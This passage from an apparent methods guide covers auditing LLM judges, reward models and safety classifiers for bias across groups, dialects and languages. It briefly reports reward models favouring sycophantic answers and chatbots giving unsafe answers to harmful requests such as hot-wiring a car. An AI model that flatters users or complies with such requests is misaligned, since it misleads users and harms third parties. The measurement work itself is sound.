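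Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest numbers of significant terms. Chance can't explain the overall pattern, because even at a lenient significance level of 10%, it would produce only about 13 significant terms out of 126. But the count is a poor guide to the size of the shifts. Each estimate uses hundreds or thousands of ratings, so even a small shift can be significant. A developer should decide in advance how large a shift would matter, then look at the odds ratios.

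All nine models are stricter than the human raters on comments about Muslims. A scale built only from the models' ratings would have counted much of this shared strictness as extra hatefulness in the comments. The human scale reveals the difference, but it can't show whether the models are oversensitive to these comments or the US crowdworkers overlooked some of the hostility in them.

The terms are also relative to each model's own severity. If a model has an overall severity of −0.5 and a B of 0.2 for comments about gay people, its severity for those comments is −0.3. It still flags them more readily than a human rater with a severity of zero, even though its odds ratio is above 1.

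The groups in this study are the targets of the comments, not their authors. A moderation system with a higher threshold for comments about gay people would leave more abuse of them online. To test whether the system treats gay users' own comments fairly, a developer would need to know who wrote each comment.

### Agreement can hide a faulty rating scale

The model's thresholds show whether a judge uses the rating categories in order. If the possible answers are "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and θ, D and C cancel out for a text, thresholds of −1 and 1 give probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. Reversing the thresholds to 1 and −1 changes these to 42%, 16% and 42%. The judge then usually picks one of the extremes, and the middle answer is never the most likely one for any text.

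Sachdeva and Boudol looked for such disorder by fitting the model to the nine language models' ratings alone. The thresholds were in order for the items on sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attacking or defending a group. The items on insult and status each had one step out of order, and those on dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order. Yet the language models agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.758, compared with 0.697 for the human raters. Judges can agree closely while using a five-point scale almost as a yes-or-no question, as long as they choose the same end of the scale for the same comments.

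Disordered thresholds are a warning sign but don't prove failure. Eckes notes that the model doesn't mathematically require thresholds to be in order, and they can be disordered because raters seldom use a middle category. Human raters can produce them too, as Kennedy and colleagues' crowdworkers did on the genocide item, which the corpus's creators reduced to two categories. Merging categories is often a sensible remedy for an AI judge as well.

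A strong rank correlation can be equally misleading. The scale built from the language models' ratings ranked the comments similarly to the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916. The milder items, on respect, attack and insult, had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. A comment had to be more severe for the models to rate it as meeting those descriptions.

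The unit of a Rasch scale depends partly on how consistent the raters are, so more consistent raters could stretch the whole scale. That wouldn't explain why only the severe items moved apart. Ratings of individual comments also suggest that the models read these items more literally than humans did. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65.2% of humans but only 22.2% of the models rated it as dehumanizing. About 88% of each group rated a comment about disabled people as calling for violence, but 75% of humans and 11% of models rated it as calling for genocide.

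When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were less severe than their overall severity predicted. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models could therefore see more comments labelled hate speech and fewer labelled dehumanizing, even though the ranking of comments barely changed.

### Twelve judges of student essays

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* applied the same model to essay grading. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. Twelve judges from four providers scored each of 977 Brazilian essays three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by US students; the provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4. The roughly 110,000 calls cost about $460 in total, so cost is not a good reason to skip such a test.

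On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges was 15 to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay prompt, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. But *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on an English language arts assessment, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

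Judges' severity was fairly stable across the eight essay topics in the Brazilian collection. Differences in how judges treated the topics explained 1.0% of the variation in scores, while overall differences in severity explained 16.7%. But between the Brazilian and English collections, judges' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged 5 of the 11 judges.

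These shifts don't show that the judges are biased against a language, because the collections also differ in their students, genres, human raters and rubrics. Sunkavalli labels the comparison exploratory. A further test suggests that the rubric alone could cause much of the shift. When the judges gave some of the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, although the essays and the language were the same. A developer who wants to compare languages should keep the rubric's structure fixed and not assume that a severity correction from one setting will work in another.

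A judge can also seem biased against a group if its severity varies with essay quality. On two of the four English prompts, all 11 judges were harsher with better essays. If group A writes better essays than group B, such a judge will seem stricter with A even if group membership has no effect on its scores. The pattern was absent on the third prompt and reversed on the fourth, so a developer has to check for it on the actual task by comparing groups at the same level of quality.

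If a judge marks down grammar because of a dialect, a halo effect can spread the penalty to other criteria, and the statistical model will treat it as general severity. Sunkavalli measured halo by the correlations between criteria that remained after the model accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. In the registered comparison, these correlations averaged 0.264 for the AI judges and 0.148 for the trained humans, which just met the registered standard for a larger halo in AI judges. However, the AI judges had scored Brazilian essays, while the humans had scored English ones.

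When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the result reversed:

| English essay set | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The matched comparison is the better evidence, but Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The estimates depend heavily on how the analyst fits the model, and Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result.

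**Version changes.** All five comparisons of an older model with a newer one showed a shift in severity greater than chance would explain. The table also gives the change in agreement with human scores, measured by a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Change in agreement, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
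| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", meaning that severity would change while agreement stayed the same. Agreement rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. The exception was Llama, which went from 30 points above the human average to 40 points below. It was about as far away as before, and its agreement showed no clear change. Monitoring agreement alone could therefore miss a judge that switches from lenient to strict.

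Version changes can also create false differences between groups. If Sonnet 4.5 scored one school's essays and Sonnet 4.6 scored another's, the second school would appear 133 points worse even if its essays were just as good. This is one reason to retest a judge after every update.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test can't rule out real reversals smaller than about 0.11. The registered prediction that AI judges would be as accurate as a second human rater failed. The best judge's error was smaller than the difference between two trained humans on only one of the four English prompts.

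Severity still matters whenever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all the essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under the judge Nova Lite. Using 100 human-scored essays to adjust the judge's average cut this share to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. A single correction removes the average error but not the errors on individual essays.

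Neither collection records the students' backgrounds, so the audit can't show whether the judges are stricter with particular groups of writers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examined this question for students' gender and first language. Gender was generally not a significant factor in scoring errors. The model made fewer scoring errors for non-native English writers when it failed to identify their language background, which suggests that recognizing the background may affect the score. But the size of the errors doesn't show whether the model was too strict or too lenient, so a developer would still need to estimate B.

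### Judges that are erratic with one group

A judge can have the right average severity for a group and still score its texts badly. If it rates one text a point too high and another a point too low, the residuals cancel and B is zero. Averaging the absolute values of the residuals detects these errors.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare 17 small open-weight judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They fitted the many-facet model to each panel separately, then looked for the ratings it predicted poorly. Between the larger judges and the three expert humans, estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.688, but the sizes of the residuals correlated at only 0.092. The two panels broadly agreed on which summaries were good, but the model predicted their ratings poorly on different summaries.

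The type of summary also made a difference. Some systems copied sentences from the article and others wrote new ones. Cong and colleagues counted a rating task as hard if its average residual was above the median for that panel. For humans, 38.9% of the tasks were hard with copied sentences and 53.7% with new ones. For the AI judges, the figures were 51.8% and 49.4%. The humans therefore rated copied summaries more consistently than new ones, but the AI judges did not. Each panel has its own median, so these figures can't be used to compare how erratic the panels were overall.

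Large residuals may also mean that the model is wrong, for instance because a criterion measures a second trait. They are still worth calculating for each group alongside B, because adjusting a judge's severity won't help a group whose texts it scores erratically.

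## Testing reward models with matched texts in two dialects

A reward model has no rubric criteria to compare, so the usual test for bias is to score matched texts in two dialects. The model's training determines whether a developer can compare those scores.

### Why the scores have no natural zero

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

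P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If they score 102 and 101, it is still 73%. The choices determine the difference between the two scores but not how high either should be.

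Reward models are commonly trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data therefore fix the rewards only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to another, and the scores would fit the same human choices just as well. Comparisons between answers to different prompts could put the prompts on one scale, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in leaving them out. Because one network scores every prompt, the shifts are probably not arbitrary, but ordinary training doesn't make them equal.

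Scores for different answers to the same prompt can be compared directly. Averaging scores over many prompts, or applying one pass mark to all of them, assumes a common scale, and that assumption needs checking. If a developer keeps the prompt fixed and rewrites only the answer in another dialect, both scores include the same unknown shift from the prompt, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the developer rewrites the prompt, the shift may change, and the gap in scores may come entirely from that change rather than from how the model rates the answers.

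How much such a gap matters depends on how the scores are used. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns to favor higher-scoring answers to each prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which ones it should favor. But a filter with the same pass mark for both dialects would reject more answers to prompts in the lower-scoring dialect, even if the answers were equally good.

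### Testing level and discrimination

To test for a shift in level, the developer scores the same answers in two dialects under the same prompts and checks whether the average gap between paired scores is zero, usually with a paired t-test. Dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps gives an effect size, Cohen's d, which the developer can use to compare reward models that score in different units.

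To test for a loss of discrimination, the developer needs two answers to each prompt, one of them known to be better. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model gives the better answer the higher score. McNemar's test compares accuracy in the two dialects using only the pairs that the model ranks correctly in one and wrongly in the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model ranks 60 of 1,000 pairs correctly only in standard English (b) and 20 correctly only in the dialect (c). Its accuracy is 4 percentage points lower in the dialect, and χ² is 1,600 / 80 = 20, well above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

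A model can fail either test and pass the other, as these invented scores show:

| Problem | Standard English: better and worse answer | Dialect: better and worse answer | Average gap | Margin between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in level | 3.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 in both |
| Loss of discrimination | 3.0 and 1.0 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 0 | 2.0, then 0.4 |

In factor analysis terms, the constant gap resembles a difference in intercepts and the smaller margin resembles a lower loading. The analogy is loose because the test doesn't estimate θ. The labels "better" and "worse" only rank the answers, so the developer can't calculate how much the score rises per unit of quality. Accuracy also falls if the scores become noisier while the loading stays the same, and it may not fall when the loading is lower. In the second row, the model still ranks the dialect answers correctly, although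 the predicted chance that a person prefers the better one has dropped from 88% to 60%. The developer should also report the average margin, because reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences as well as their order.

Translating a text into another language can shift the level of its scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single pass mark, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Across the study, adjusting each language's scores by a constant removed 61% of the gap in acceptance rates on average. A constant can't remove the rest, partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others.

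Zhou and colleagues translated both the prompts and the answers, so some of the shift may come from the prompts. The shift could still cause harm in a filter, but it is weak evidence for their suggestion that a language model in training could earn more reward by switching languages. Testing that suggestion requires keeping the prompt fixed. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) did this by translating only the answers, and found that two reward models favored English, the language with the lowest average reward in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the difference in design may not explain the whole contrast.

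Some uses don't need a common scale. *CroCo* (2026), a method for training language models on their own answers in several languages, requires only that the reward model rank answers consistently within each language.

### African American Language

Researchers already knew that toxicity classifiers are more likely to label tweets in African American Language (AAL) offensive. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for similar problems in 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly. The other five are language models trained by direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Their score for an answer is based on how much more likely they are to produce it than the model they were trained from.

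The texts came from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Mire and colleagues removed the items that contained code, which left 1,843, and used automatic rules to translate the prompts and answers from what they call White Mainstream English into AAL. Ten rules changed grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier checks, AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4% of the time. They rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

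For the level test, Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAL and mainstream versions of them:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on translated texts | Lower in AAL for all 17 models, significantly so for 12 |
| Level of translated answers, prompt in AAL | All 17 scored the mainstream answers higher (d from 0.34 to 0.85) |
| Level of translated answers, prompt in mainstream English | All 17 scored the mainstream answers higher (d from 0.39 to 0.96) |
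| Level of human-written texts, no prompt | 6 models favored mainstream English, 9 favored AAL and 2 showed no clear preference |

Average accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, with drops of 1 to 7 points for individual models. Some of the errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN as "1234" when the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when it was in AAL.

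The comparisons with a fixed prompt are the most informative about training, because a language model trained on these rewards would learn to answer AAL prompts in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on the construct the score is supposed to measure. Dialect shouldn't affect a measure of accuracy, but the gap could be partly justified if the score is supposed to measure what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

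The translations are the main weakness. Some of the respelling rules garbled the text, turning "each other" into "eat otha" and "inclusive" into "inclusify". That could justify a lower score, and it could also make good and bad answers harder to tell apart. On the human-written texts, which avoid this problem, the preference for mainstream English is no longer consistent. But tweets without a prompt are very different from the models' training data, so these results are inconclusive too. A developer could add a similar number of meaningless misspellings to the mainstream texts and see whether accuracy falls as much.

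Mire and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little AAL. The public datasets used to train the models had average AAL scores of 0.05 to 0.08 on a dialect classifier, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. This is a plausible partial explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training a reward model on more AAL.

### A gap that changes direction with the task

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem came in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for AAL, and the correct answer stayed the same. Elle subtracted the answer's score with the AAL version from its score with the standard version. The average gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten models. Five scored the answer higher with the standard version, and three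 scored it higher with the AAL version.

The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Problems | Average gap, all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 313 | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | 300 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | 362 | −0.08 |
| Planning | 225 | −0.14 |

Weighted by the number of problems in each task, the average gap is about +0.07, which means slightly higher scores for standard English. A developer who saw only this average would miss that the gap on algorithms is six times as large and that the other dialect scores higher on logic and planning. The average depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the models, and without the algorithm problems it would be about −0.05. Subtracting 0.07 from every standard-English score would leave most of the algorithm gap in place and widen the logic and planning gaps.

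Pooling across models causes a second problem because each model scores in its own unit. Ai2's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model had a gap of +0.41 when built on the base version of Llama and −0.19 when built on the version trained to follow instructions. Both gaps are highly significant, but they largely cancel in an average. A model with widely spread scores also affects the average more than one with a narrow range. The developer should standardize the gaps within each model and report them by task and by model. Elle's task gaps were all small by Cohen's d, at 0.25 or less.

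These gaps don't show that reinforcement learning would pass the bias on to a language model, because the dialect changed in the prompt, not the answer. To show that, the developer would have to show that the score differences between answers change when the prompt's dialect changes.

Testing the reward models on a list of dialect words would have been a poor substitute for testing them on full texts. Elle also scored single tokens (words or parts of words) as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". Tokens found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in the standard texts. A developer relying on that result would have wrongly expected the reward models to score dialect higher in every task.

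### Whose preferences the scores reflect

Matched texts can't show whose preferences a reward model has learned. A model that has learned one social group's preferences can apply them equally to both dialects and pass both tests. An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 US demographic groups. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions. Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100% and measured how closely they matched each group's answers.

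How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on which model it was. On a second dataset, the best scored 0.93 out of 1 and the worst 0.73. But the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Three ways of telling the model to answer as a member of a group all had very little effect.

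The overall figures are hard to interpret because the conversion into shares depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Scores of 1 and 0 become shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 3 and 0 become 95% and 5%, although the preferred answer is the same. A model whose scores are close together will produce nearly even shares, and may match evenly divided groups for that reason alone. The rankings of groups may have the same problem. Most of the data also date from the third quarter of 2024, so they describe older models.

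These leanings come from the base model as well as the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models while controlling the source and quantity of the data, and the differences in values persisted. A developer who changes the base model should therefore repeat the tests even if the preference data stay the same.

### What can go wrong after a fix

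A developer who finds a dialect penalty may want to correct the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for simple biases that can be applied after training and needs little labelled data. They found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), despite earlier work on these problems.

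Lamparth and colleagues show how removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Comparing training without the penalty to training with the strongest one, they found these changes:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
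| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the language model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that it happens because features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when one stops earning reward, training shifts to another.

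They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the answers the language model writes after training on the corrected reward, and the same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to certify success.

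Lamparth and colleagues did not test a correction for dialect, but the same problem could arise with one. If AAL answers in the training data tend to be shorter or less formal, a reward model that no longer penalizes dialect could still penalize those features. Repeating the tests of level and discrimination on the original matched texts is necessary but not enough. The developer should also take at least two language models and either train each one briefly against the corrected reward or use the reward to pick the best of many answers from each. Human raters can then compare the answers to the same questions in both dialects, while the developer checks for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

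## Testing safety judges and classifiers across languages and dialects

The best-documented dialect bias in safety classifiers concerns African American English (AAE), also called African American Language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive content. They then compared each classifier's errors on tweets in AAE and in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. Its accuracy did not reveal this bias, because it was higher for AAE (94%) than for white-aligned English (88%), probably because crowdworkers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, which left few inoffensive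 ones to misclassify.

The labels were partly at fault. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 of the tweets. When asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text answered "yes" for 42.5% of the AAE tweets. The share was 33.1% among workers who also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, because some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original labels were too harsh, the 46% is probably an underestimate, because it counts a tweet as inoffensive only if the original crowdworkers did.

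Toxicity ratings also vary with the raters' own beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer who uses such ratings as the reference measure could therefore miss both AAE that is wrongly flagged and anti-Black language that is not flagged.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect labels, a classifier can learn and amplify a false link between AAE and abuse. Sampling could create such a link. The smaller collection started from a list of hate-speech terms, so it may contain few ordinary AAE tweets without those terms. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five classifiers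 tended to label AAE tweets as abusive more often.

### What recent tests of classifiers find

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older open classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. This is weak evidence of bias, because Ghimire did not match the tweets across dialects and assumed all were harmless. If the samples differed in how much abuse they contained, part of the gap is impact (a real group difference) rather than bias. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) has a better design. It starts from statements people have already labelled, rewrites them in other language varieties, and measures a judge's agreement with humans separately from its consistency across languages and dialects.

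Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. Their texts came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native-speaking experts wrote or validated. One set was harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because it quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. The other expressed hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Sabadin and colleagues report both kinds of error, along with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a system scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. These are some of the results for two recent systems, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard:

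| System and language | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard, Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard, romanized Hindi | 20% | 77% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, English | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69% | 16% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, romanized Hindi | 57% | 40% | 0.54 |

Both systems hardly distinguish hateful from harmless Hindi texts, and they miss far more of the hate in Hindi than in other languages. They also raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi, so a developer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that they treat Hindi speakers best. Larger models did not fix the poor detection. Across nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but AUC barely changed in Arabic and romanized Hindi.

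An older toxicity classifier had a different fault. It was poor at separating hateful from harmless texts in every language, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.64, and its typical score for harmless texts ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At the same threshold, it flagged 42% of the harmless French texts and 58% of the harmless Portuguese ones. Adjusting the threshold for each language could even out the false alarm rates, but it wouldn't make the classifier better at recognizing hate.

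Chance also inflates the measured gap between the best and worst languages. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and a developer tests 100 texts per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 texts per language, they will still differ by 4.6 points. Qwen3Guard 8B's false alarm rates differed across languages by no more than chance would produce, but its rates of missed hate differed by far more.

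The texts in different languages were not translations of one another, so some may have been harder to classify. Also, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops the kind of moderation system they advocate, but they didn't test any of its products.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

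When a chatbot's answers are rated more harmful in one language than another, the chatbot may be less safe in that language, translation may have changed the prompts, or the judge may score the answers differently. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use an item response model to separate some of these causes. The model treats prompts as items and languages as groups, and it measures the chatbots, not the judge.

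The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests intended to elicit harmful answers, each in English and nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues put every prompt ten times to 61 model configurations, which were 16 models from five families at up to four randomness settings. This produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 rated them from 1 (a full violation) to 5 (a safe refusal), with 0 for invalid answers, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as safe. They model the probability of a safe answer as

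P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here α is the prompt's discrimination. The other terms are in the table, with an example of how a biased judge could distort each:

| Term | What it stands for | Judge bias that could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A model's robustness, with English as the baseline | Leniency towards one model's style |
| δ | How much that robustness changes in another language | Leniency towards one model's answers in that language |
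| β | A prompt's hardness in English | Strictness on one topic |
| γ | A language's difficulty for all models and prompts | Strictness with every answer in that language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Misreading answers to that prompt in that language |

The last term, τ, is DIF. Suppose α is 1, a model has a θ of 1, and a prompt has a β of −1. In English, where δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If the model has a δ of −0.2 in Swahili and the language has a γ of 0.3, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%.

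Like other item response models, Zhang and colleagues' model needs anchors, here to separate γ from τ. They first kept only the prompts that got safe answers between 5% and 95% of the time. For each remaining prompt, they calculated Lord's χ² between English and each other language and averaged the results. They used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors.

They gave τ for these anchors a tight prior, an assumption built into the model before it is fitted to the data, which keeps τ close to zero without forcing it to be exactly zero. For the other 275 prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most gaps towards zero but lets a few be large. They had to allow small departures from zero in the anchors because a prompt could work identically in one language and differently in another, so the usual purification procedure left no anchors at all.

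The anchors are more stable than the other prompts, but they aren't invariant. Logistic regression flagged them for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. In simulations, the selection method worked well when gaps in opposite directions balanced out. When half the prompts had DIF and all of it went in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, worse than picking at random. τ is therefore best read as a difference from the anchors, not as an absolute measure of bias.

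### Failures in English and faulty translations

Earlier studies had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. In this study, however, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali.

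The 22 configurations are not independent, because all four DeepSeek configurations are one model at different settings and the Grok ones come from four models. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one setting per model, 6 of 16 models failed most in English. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, but these 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more from the GPT family. The evidence that some models are least safe in English is therefore stronger than the evidence about which models those are.

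Some answers might be safe only because the model did not understand the question. An audit of the Grok answers found signs of this in 2.2% of cases, and removing those answers changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

The prompt-specific gaps follow the expected pattern more closely. Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts whose τ was larger than the absolute value of the language's γ, meaning they were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall effect. These made up 44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The comparison is rough because γ differs between languages, so the same τ can count in one language but not in another.

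Extreme gaps helped identify faulty translations. The largest was for a request for help hot-wiring a car, which had a τ of 8.2 in Bengali. A native speaker found that the Bengali version was about warming the car up. Other translations changed selling "drugs" to selling medicine, and drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps came from severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. A helpful answer to a mistranslated request may be harmless, so the item no longer measures safety as its English version does.

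However, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variance in τ, so mistranslation doesn't explain most of the gaps. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with extreme gaps and perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. For example, a request for someone's US Social Security number may seem less threatening to a Bengali speaker.

### Could the judge have caused the differences?

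The model has no term for the judge, so Zhang and colleagues ran several separate checks on GPT-5.2's ratings.

Two human evaluators rated 300 answers, 30 in each language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Their kappas were 0.80 and 0.83, although a breakdown by language gives the second evaluator an overall kappa of 0.93. Averaged over the two evaluators, kappa was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. These differences are unreliable with only 30 answers per language. For example, if five of the 30 are unsafe and the judge misses one, kappa falls from 1.00 to 0.87. Native speakers evaluated only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. The study relied on Google Translate for the other languages, including the three with perfect kappas, so translation could have hidden problems in those answers.

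Two other judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rescored 9,450 answers. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.75 overall. By language, it ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean, with English at 0.78. Changing the judge also changed the failure rates. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% under the original judge to 9.7% under Claude. DeepSeek's rose from 2.8% to 3.6% under Claude and fell to 2.0% under Gemini.

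**Disagreement and DIF.** If noisy judging had created the gaps, the judges should have disagreed most about the prompts with large gaps. Disagreement correlated only 0.10 with the size of τ. But the judges' safe-or-unsafe verdicts differed in 17.7% of cases for the 100 largest gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest, and the kappa between GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell from 0.76 to 0.45. The choice of judge matters most for the prompts developers would be most likely to investigate.

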